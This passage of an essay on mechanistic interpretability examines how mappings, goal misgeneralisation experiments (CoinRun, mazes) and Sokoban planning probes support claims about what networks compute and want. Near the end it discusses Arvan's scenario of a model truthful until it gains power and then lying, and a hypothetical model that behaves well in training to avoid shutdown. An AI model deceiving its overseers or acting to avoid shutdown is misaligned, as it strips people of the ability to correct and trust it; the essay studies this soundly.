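They then tested language models with up to 410 million weights on completing sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". Models with random weights cannot do this, but with the mapping, nearly every swap still had the result the algorithm predicted. In these cases the rule is in the mapping, just as the rule for adding is in the calculator when a language model uses one.

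### Putnam and the rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1988. He claimed that any ordinary physical object implements every computation of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program for a pedestrian crossing alternates between "walk" and "wait". A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different state every minute. If we call its first, third and fifth states "walk" and its second, fourth and sixth states "wait", the rock has run the program.

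The obvious objection is that we chose the mapping after seeing what the rock did. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that to implement a program, a system must have the right causal structure. Each of the program's variables needs its own part in the system, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies, even in situations that never arise. For example, a crossing program may respond to a button press, but no part of the rock would.

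Causal abstraction makes this reply precise, since a swap tests what would happen if some internal value were different. But a theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that the reply isn't enough. Under their mappings, the network responds correctly to every swap for any algorithm that gives the same answers and fits inside it, so it counts as implementing all of them. Kripke said that a physical description of a calculator doesn't determine which program it runs. If any mapping is acceptable, a description of a network similarly doesn't determine its procedure, even when we agree on which function it computes.

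Geiger and colleagues accept this. They count all these cases as implementation but say that only some of them are explanatory. They argue that a complicated mapping is all we need if we want to control one network's known behaviour at one time. That seems right about control. But people who say that a network combines angles usually mean to deny that it looks up its answers in a table. If implementation requires so little, both descriptions may be true of the same network, so whatever makes such an attribution true has to include some restriction on the mapping.

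### Limiting how complicated the mapping can be

Most researchers allow only *linear* mappings, such as rotations, in which each variable depends on weighted sums of activations. This restriction makes sense because units also work with weighted sums, so they can immediately use information in that form. They may not be able to use information that takes a long calculation to extract.

But linearity cannot be a strict requirement. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that encode a symbol's position in the size of an activity pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. A linear mapping cannot separate position from identity. The researchers knew of no similar case in a large language model trained on ordinary text, though someone may find one.

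Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better score. In their largest language model, the linear mapping's score improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complicated mapping scored nearly perfectly from the start. They find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into an argument for linear mappings. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model at the task, so it too may have supplied part of the answer.

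Instead of choosing a fixed limit, we can try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network. If the mapping does almost as well there, its success with the trained network is weak evidence about what that network learned. Researchers have used comparable controls for probes, which raise the same worry. Comparing against an untrained network seems more principled than insisting on linearity, because it tests whether the mapping itself accounts for the success in each case.

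Neither approach leads to a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mapped variables to the activations of individual units or groups of units, without any rotation, and still found 159 acceptable mappings. Restricting mappings can stop them from doing the computation themselves, but it doesn't narrow the choice to one mapping when a network contains two copies of the same value.

### Testing the explanation on new inputs

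Another reply is that a good explanation should work for inputs other than those used to find it. In one experiment with the sentences about Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues tested their mapping on names absent from its training examples, and its score dropped sharply. If the mapping had captured how the model keeps track of people, it should have worked for new names too.

This requirement is justified because an attribution is partly a claim about what the system would do in other situations. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she really checks each pair and compares the results, she should also succeed with up and down arrows, as long as she can tell them apart. They also cite research in which finding a language model's internal variables for a task helped predict whether the model would handle variants of it. One such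 task is deciding whether a price falls within a given range, and a variant might use a different currency.

How much this test rules out depends on how new the inputs are. The complicated mappings usually did well on new examples that resembled the old ones and failed only with new names. For hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues found good mappings without much trouble for two of the three algorithms they tried. Only the third, which begins by copying the first object, fits Geiger and colleagues' suggestion that such mappings are very hard to find in practice, which would make them less of a worry.

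An XOR network has only four possible inputs, so there may be no new ones left to test. Testing on new inputs can expose a mapping that only memorised its examples, but it can't distinguish between explanations that agree on every possible input.

### Asking for a shorter description or a proof

A good explanation is usually much shorter than what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of an idealised pendulum, whose position at every moment follows from one equation and its starting conditions. They add that not every compression is an explanation, since a zip file may be no easier to understand than the original.

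If we count the length of both the algorithm and the mapping, the explanations in the theorem can be very long, because their mappings may need a separate entry for each input. The formula for modular addition is much shorter, since it replaces over a million scores with a few cosines and coefficients. Shorter explanations are more convenient, and they may also be more likely to be true. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks tend towards solutions with short descriptions.

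However, the length of a description depends on the language we use to write it. Kripke made a similar complaint about simplicity. The choice of language matters a great deal if two explanations differ by one logic gate, but hardly at all if one is a page long and the other is a list of a million cases. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should dismiss a quite different explanation for having one extra unit, and report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

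A preference for simple algorithms also affects what counts as a mistake, as it did with Smith, who forgets to carry. Suppose a network behaves like the two-step algorithm for hierarchical equality, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can call this a mistake only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though a version that includes the exception would fit the network better.

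One reason they give for preferring the simpler algorithm is that a larger system containing the network might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. This seems a better reason than simplicity alone, because researchers could investigate whether the larger system does this.

One could also require an explanation to help prove something about the network, such as that it answers correctly for every input in some range. The proof has to follow from the network's actual weights, so a plausible explanation isn't enough. A mapping that has to be checked separately for each input wouldn't help either, because one could just check the answers. But two explanations might support equally short proofs, and a proof that the answers are correct need not show which procedure produces them.

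### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They also say that having several explanations may not matter if we only want to predict and control a network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a network, while a guarantee about its behaviour may need a very precise one. This is a good reason to accept both a general and a more detailed description of modular addition. But Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and level of detail constant and still found many explanations, so differences in purpose cannot account for them.

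Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a network that generalises contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which they call the *ur-explanation*. They call our explanation *faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. They are right to ask for more than correct outputs, but we need a mapping to decide whether a step matches. The unit that counts the inputs matches both "not both" and "neither", depending on which counts we treat as true, and faithfulness doesn't determine that choice.

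A more helpful requirement of theirs is that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible result would count against it. Sutter and colleagues have proved that a suitable mapping nearly always exists, so if any mapping is allowed, the claim that a network uses a certain algorithm can hardly fail, and finding a mapping is no evidence for it. This is a reason to decide which mappings to allow before looking at the results, whether or not linear mappings are the right choice.

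### What a theory of the machinery has to include

Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their networks but could not tell from the weights alone which procedure a network used. To support an attribution, a theory has to specify an algorithm and a mapping that is too weak to carry out the algorithm by itself. The theory also has to pass tests it could have failed, including tests on new inputs where there are any.

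The theory must also account for the parts it leaves out. If two units represent OR and the theory mentions only one, it may predict the network's answers perfectly but fail when someone disables that unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for each exclusion, such as evidence that removing the part makes no difference.

When several explanations remain, we can attribute to the network only what they have in common, unless a further test separates them. Geiger and colleagues think such tests should include further learning, since we often want to know how a network will change as well as what it does now. In the network we ran by hand, reducing the second unit's effect on the output to zero would turn XOR into OR. Someone who thinks this unit represents AND can predict this change, whereas a table of the network's four answers gives no reason to expect it.

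## A game-playing agent trained to reach a coin

People attribute goals as well as rules to networks. In our imaginary corridor game, one observer said the network wanted the coin, but nobody had moved the coin to see whether the network would follow it. Researchers have run this test in a real game.

### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether game-playing programs could cope with levels they had not been trained on. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns any reward, but since it is always at the end of the level, a program can collect it by running to the end without responding to the coin at all.

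In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) by *reinforcement learning*, which is training from rewards such as a game's score. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

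This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. The reward itself was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so counting coins can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often their agent would have missed the coin if the coin had been invisible. The agent missed it slightly less often than that, so the coin may have had a small influence on it.

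The agent did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. The reward was unchanged, so the improvement came from examples in which the coin and the end of the level were in different places. Such examples don't always help so quickly. In a maze game, they trained a mouse to find cheese that was always within a region at the upper right. The mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

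*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a second character usually visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it round the obstacles and repeatedly lost points, doing far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe its past rewards. When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation, because in the second the agent no longer did anything competently.

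### A habit or a goal

An observer might describe the CoinRun agent as wanting to reach the end of the level or as having a habit of running right. An agent with a habit responds to a situation with a particular movement, while an agent with a goal should use whatever movement achieves the outcome. The agent's skill at avoiding enemies does not show which description is correct, because "run right, and jump if something is in the way" could also be a habit.

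Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. If the agent was trying to get to the wall, where the coin had always been, it should have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. This counts against saying that its goal was to reach the end of the level, if "the end" means the place beside the wall. But its goal might still have been to get as far right as possible, and we would need other tests to distinguish that from a habit of moving right.

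| Attribution | Permeable end wall | Character starts in the middle, with the end wall on the left | The only way forward begins by going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of running right | Goes through | Runs right | Gets stuck |
| Goal of getting as far right as possible | Goes through | Runs right | Goes left, then right |
| Goal of reaching the end wall | Stops or comes back | Runs left | Goes left, then right |

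The detour in the last column is the test that separates a habit of running right from both goals. The test could still mislead, because the agent had little need to go left during training and might get stuck for lack of skill. Shah and colleagues suggest counting a model as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little extra training. A researcher could use that standard to check whether the agent can make detours, though the extra training might also change its goal.

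*CoinRun* describes a situation in which the standard agent stayed stuck, while an agent trained differently went back for the coin. Going back is hard to explain as a habit of running right. The maze experiments provide better evidence of a goal than CoinRun does. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The way to a corner of a maze often leads away from it at first, so the mouse could not have got there by always going in one direction.

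### Many goals for the same behaviour

An agent that runs past a coin may not want it, or may want it and be bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between such explanations. They had in mind a machine that watches a person, infers what she wants and helps her get it. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both her goal and how well she pursues it.

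A *reward function* R represents the goal by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation. A goal and a planner together explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

Suppose a character stands between a coin on its left and the end of the level on its right, and always goes right. At least four explanations fit:

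| What it wants | Reward for going left | Reward for going right | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the end | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest reward |
| To avoid the end | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| To get the coin | 1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Goes right whatever the rewards |

The first agent maximises a reward, and the second minimises the negative of that reward. They act alike in every situation because the two minus signs cancel. In general, if a planner p and a reward R explain a policy, so do −p (which treats every reward as its negative) and −R, and no experiment on behaviour could distinguish the two pairs.

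Armstrong and Mindermann also show that *any* reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to suit it, because the planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour we observed. The last row of the table is an example. If we swapped the coin and the end and the character went left, we could reject the habit of going right. But someone could replace it with a more complicated habit that includes the new case, much as the sceptic moves the threshold for quus.

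Simplicity gives us little reason to reject these strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Given any pair that explains the behaviour, a program can compute that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. With a little more code, it can then produce a planner that always behaves this way, together with a reward of zero. The program for this strange pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair that works. The pair with two minus signs also needs only a slightly longer program than the original pair.

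A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, on the other hand, has to include the details of her biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it will be longer than the strange explanations. Like any argument from short descriptions, theirs depends on the language in which the descriptions are written.

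They conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as choosing reasonably. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

An agent that wants to avoid the end of the level but always chooses the worst option for that goal behaves exactly like one that wants to reach the end and always chooses the best option. Someone who only wants to predict the network can therefore use either description. The difference matters to someone who wants to improve the network's planning, because if the first description were true, a better planner would make the agent run away from the end of the level.

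Less extreme versions of the problem occur in practice. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. They describe its goal as collecting keys. One could also say that it wanted to open chests but overestimated how many keys it needed. The corner of the screen displayed the keys the agent was already carrying, and it sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach them. This is easier to explain if the agent was drawn to anything that looked like a key, but sufficiently bad planning could also explain it.

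### Goals as good predictions

On one view, having a goal just means behaving in a way that the goal predicts well. This view goes back to Dennett, who reported the remark about the chess program and its queen. He called explaining a system by its beliefs and goals the *intentional stance*. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe the stance as one level of explanation, which we can use when a system is too complex to explain by its physics or its design. Several such explanations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

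Shah and colleagues base their definition on this view. A model's behaviour is *consistent with* a goal in some setting if we can see the model as pursuing that goal well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. By this standard, the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training was consistent both with getting the coin and with reaching the end of the level. The definition leaves open which goal the agent "really" had before someone moved the coin, because on this view the question may have no answer.

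Langosco and colleagues use a more mathematical test, which Laurent Orseau and others had proposed in 2018. It compares two hypotheses about a route τ. According to one, the route comes from an *agent*, which heads for some goal. According to the other, it comes from a *device*, which responds in a fixed way to what it senses. Each hypothesis gives the route a probability, averaged over the possible goals or devices:

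- p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × (prior probability of goal R)
- p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × (prior probability of device d)

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device on average. The researchers tested this definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using routes they generated themselves. Some routes led to the square where the goal used to be, as in the maze experiments. These were roughly eight million times more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. Other routes wandered at random until they met one memorised path, and these had only about a 7% chance of coming from an agent, according to the test.

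These results partly depend on what a device can sense. Here, a device could sense only the square in front of it, so it could hardly head for a distant square. If it could also sense its own position, it could follow a table of moves that led to the goal from anywhere, and the choice between the two hypotheses would depend much more on their prior probabilities. Langosco and colleagues accept that such priors are hard to choose for realistic goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical.

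Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2024. As Rajcic and Søgaard explain it, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing it is trying to bring that outcome about. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest for wanting cheese, and one that always makes the single best move towards it scores highest.

Measures like this can compare possible goals only where the goals lead to different behaviour. On the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same moves, so they would get the same score. The measures also deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that a system with a goal tends to choose what serves it, which excludes the agent that always takes the lowest reward. This assumption seems reasonable for a network that training has selected for earning reward, but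 it comes from what we know about training, not from the behaviour we measured.

### Goals inside the system

According to the *structural* view, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and helps cause its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard connect this view with philosophical theories on which actions come from an agent's beliefs and desires. On this view, the chess program that carried out a plain instruction to bring its queen out did not have the goal of doing so, however well that goal predicted its moves.

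In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein combine the two approaches by asking whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Both seem necessary for the structural view, because a system could represent an outcome without trying to bring it about.

The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images of the game and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. In the levels with a wall the character could pass through, the estimate was highest just before the character reached the wall, but the actor went straight through. Anyone who assumed the agent's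 goal was whatever the critic rated most highly would have predicted the wrong move. To attribute a goal on structural grounds, we have to find a representation that affects what the agent does. Researchers have since tried to do this by looking for plans inside another game-playing network.

An agent may also pursue an outcome without representing it as a whole, so it would be a mistake to look only for a representation of the goal itself. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked the animals' progress through a task instead of the particular goal. A structural account could include this if changing the representation of progress changed what the mice did next.

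### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in an August 2025 paper that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They think such a measure reflects only how well a system fits the model a researcher chose to describe it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern unusual cases. In a maze without cheese, no move is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure gives zero when a system cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all behaviour then scores zero, so the score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They also point out that the mathematics becomes impractical when two mice react to each other, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do.

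Their more general objection is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. They see no general way to decide between such descriptions without precise definitions, which would be impractical outside simple games.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find a network's goals by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal.

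This experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would presumably tell them apart, so their weights must contain the difference in a form the classifiers did not detect. The networks also only sorted points into groups, and it is doubtful that this involves a goal. Nobody intervened on the networks to see which internal states mattered.

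The objection about detail is better, but an experiment can often show which of two descriptions fits when the difference matters to us. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass the line to reach the gem. So "find something yellow" described its goal better than "find a line", whichever mathematical model we prefer. Some finer distinctions will always be untested, such as between two shades of yellow, so we should attribute only as much detail as the evidence supports. We can still say that the agent preferred yellow.

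Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They prefer to study behaviour in realistic simulations with several agents, where researchers can observe how persistently a system pursues something without first deciding what its goal is. Such simulations would help find new situations, but researchers would still have to choose which ones to include.

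### Arvan's argument about language models

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), that no research can reliably show which goal a language model has learned. A model can face a practically unlimited number of prompts and situations, and researchers can test only a few. In particular, nobody has tested a model that actually had power over humanity.

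He compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. All the evidence available before that date fits both equally well. He argues that examining the model's internals does not help, because researchers can observe them only in the situations they test.

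The second function has the same form as quus, with a date in place of a large number. That date has passed without any model taking power, but Arvan could choose a later one. He is right that no finite set of tests can *prove* that a model will always tell the truth, but he draws the stronger conclusion that safety tests can give only an illusion of success.

One reply is that, as with benzene, we could raise the same doubt about any law of nature, such as whether gravity will stop next year. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* answers that we can safely prefer simple explanations of nature, but not of language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex and unintended consequences. This may be true, but then the argument no longer rests only on there being infinitely many rival functions, since gravity has infinitely many rivals too. It also depends on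 whether training is likely to produce one of the dangerous functions, which researchers can investigate.

In academic work, Arvan has also argued that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones. But counting functions is not enough to determine their probabilities. The network that learned to add modulo 113 was not trained on 8,939 of the possible pairs. Each of these pairs has 113 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training examples has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of these functions is addition. The network still learned to add because weight decay and the rest of its training favoured that function.

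This doesn't mean that training will favour the function we want. In CoinRun it favoured the wrong one, which was not a contrived function defined by a date. Shah and colleagues say that considering goal misgeneralisation shows only that both outcomes are possible, and that the tendencies of the model and its training usually make one much more likely. They also describe a hypothetical model that behaves well in training because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. In training, it would give the same answers as a model that shared our goals. Arvan is right to worry about this, but the worry depends on what such a model could know and how training would shape it, not on how many functions fit the data.

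His own remedy also needs the kind of inference he rejects. He thinks models will behave well enough only if we use police, military and social practices to reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour, as we do with people. But a threat deters a system only if the system wants to avoid what we threaten. If we could not infer from any evidence what a model wants, we could not know which threats would work, or whether it would keep responding to them after midnight.

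A model that starts lying when it gains power must have something inside it that detects the change and something that alters its answers as a result. Researchers can look for these parts before the model gains power by changing its activations directly, including to states that none of their tests produced, and seeing whether it begins to lie. They might be able to check every part of a small network. A language model is much harder to check because its ordinary tasks already require it to understand dates and power and to write false sentences in stories. A switch that makes it lie when it gains power might consist of only a few connections between these abilities. Researchers can still explain only a small part of how such a model works, so they may find a switch of this kind but cannot yet rule one out.

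## A puzzle-playing agent whose plans can be read and changed

Some of the clearest evidence for a goal in the structural sense comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes any box in its way, unless a wall or another box is on the box's far side. It cannot pull, so it can never move a box out of a corner. A player who pushes each box to the nearest target may find too late that the first box blocks the way to the second. In training, the agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and lost the point if it pushed the box off again. It earned 10 more for filling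 all four targets and lost 0.01 for each step.

Some game-playing programs plan by searching through possible moves with a procedure their programmers wrote. This agent, whose design Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no such procedure and no built-in model of the game. Its network has three layers. Each has a grid of activations that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these grids in three rounds, or *ticks*, before each move. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

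It also solved more of the harder levels when researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests planning, though a complicated set of habits might also benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for plans that the agent forms, evaluates by their consequences and acts on.

### Reading the plan

They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only that square's 32 activations in one layer.

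Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls when a probe misses a push or predicts one that never happens. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. A control probe that received the contents of the square instead of the activations scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Control probes that also received the neighbouring squares reached only about 0.4, so the probes given activations were probably not computing the routes themselves.

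The predictions form chains of arrows from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The plan seems more like a map than a list of moves, because probes for the agent's move a given number of steps ahead did only modestly better than their controls.

The map changes from tick to tick. Chains grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they meet. Sometimes the network marks a short route that would trap a box, then replaces it with a longer one. In other levels it sends two boxes to the same target, then redirects one. Bush and colleagues take these examples as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. They also kept the agent still for five steps in 1,000 games and found that the map predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went by.

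Specially built levels show what the extra time is for. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its entrance, and another box and target at its far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push this box out of the way first. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without extra time, but needed to stand still for three steps to solve at least half of those with fourteen-square corridors. We would expect this if a planned route has to extend backward from the far end before it can affect the first move.

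### Changing the plan

A probe could detect a plan that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan would change what the agent does. They built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern of activations that the probe associates with "never" on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted on the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

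As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table shows the average success rates over 200 levels of each type.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

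The random patterns did surprisingly well in some cases, and their results varied widely. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The third-layer result for boxes is the most convincing because random patterns almost never worked there.

Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on levels, similar to those with corridors, that it could not solve without extra time. Adding the pattern for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, enabled it to solve many of them, though how many depended on the layer. Disturbing a network can easily make it perform worse, but an improvement is harder to explain unless the added pattern supplied something the network could use as part of a plan.

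### How much of the network the explanation covers

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found a plan in another network of the same design, and could use it to predict the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and that training encouraged the pacing.

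Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined that network's weights. Each of its three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel has one activation for every square. They could read much of the plan from these activations without probes. In one channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will go right.

The weights between channels extend the routes. If "push right" is active on one square, some weights activate it on the next square to the right, and others activate it on the square to the left, so routes can grow backward from targets. The network applies the same weights at every square, so one mechanism handles a push to the right anywhere on the board, as Davies's mirror constraint requires.

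Walls produce negative activations, which erase a route as the same weights carry them back along it. When the researchers made the negative activations near one wall positive, the network planned a route through that wall. Channels for different directions also suppress one another, so the network keeps the strongest route at a square.

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Doing it to 37 channels chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels disturbed does not fully explain the difference. They found similar channels and weights in four more networks with different random starting weights.

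They call this a partial explanation. They could not interpret 21 channels, and 29 of the 59 plan channels mix several directions. Even for the channels that track box movements, a simple formula based on the board and future moves had a correlation of only about 0.66 with the activations, though they regard this as a lower bound. They also cannot explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and move another, or why shifting its starting position by one square sometimes changes its choice of route. Their account of how routes form and turn into moves is good, but they explain less well how the agent chooses between routes.

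### A mouse that follows a false cheese

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), looked for the goal itself in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a simulated mouse trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for path length, as if seeing cheese nearby attracted the mouse even with a wall in between.

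Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer were active where the cheese was. They then set one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a high value at a place with no cheese. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

To check what the channels carried, the researchers replaced the values in all 11 with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly through the cheese's location. But the mouse was hard to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese also worked better than any change to the channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

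Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. That seems too strong if it means that changing the channels changes what the mouse wants. If we tell a hungry person that the cheese is in the kitchen and she goes there, we have changed her belief about where it is, but she still wants cheese. The false activation may likewise change only the mouse's belief about where the cheese is.

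Another of their experiments supports this reading. They computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, though we would expect it to if the difference measured how much the mouse wanted cheese.

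The cheese's stored location is therefore part of a goal only because later weights turn it into moves towards that place. A network could also use a stored location to avoid something. To change the goal, a researcher would have to make the channels mark a different object or change how the later weights use them.

### From a plan to a goal

The Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them, but this doesn't establish that it has the goal of getting boxes onto targets. A satnav also plans a route to a stored location and finds another when roadworks block the way, yet we would say that the driver, rather than the satnav, wants to get there. We also need to know what makes the agent's plans end at targets.

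Part of the answer comes from Taufeeque and colleagues' analysis, which found that weights leading from the input start a piece of a route wherever the board shows a box or a target. Training presumably shaped these weights because routes from boxes to targets led to points. After training, the network can keep starting routes there without representing points or the idea that a filled target is good. In this respect it resembles Cummins's chess program with the plain instruction to bring its queen out. But that program only carried out its instruction, whereas the Sokoban agent works out different steps in each level and revises them when they fail.

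Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that their agent is a *mesa-optimizer*, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They also say that its plan channels act somewhat like a *value function*, an estimate of how good each action would be. Targets contribute positive activation and obstacles negative, and the network follows the route with the most activation.

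Their own experiment shows how far this value function differs from the training reward, which in their version of the game subtracted 0.1 for every step. They started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The agent usually takes short routes because they are usually completed first, and its plan channels don't seem to record length. A rule of preferring the shortest route fits the agent's behaviour on ordinary levels without guiding it.

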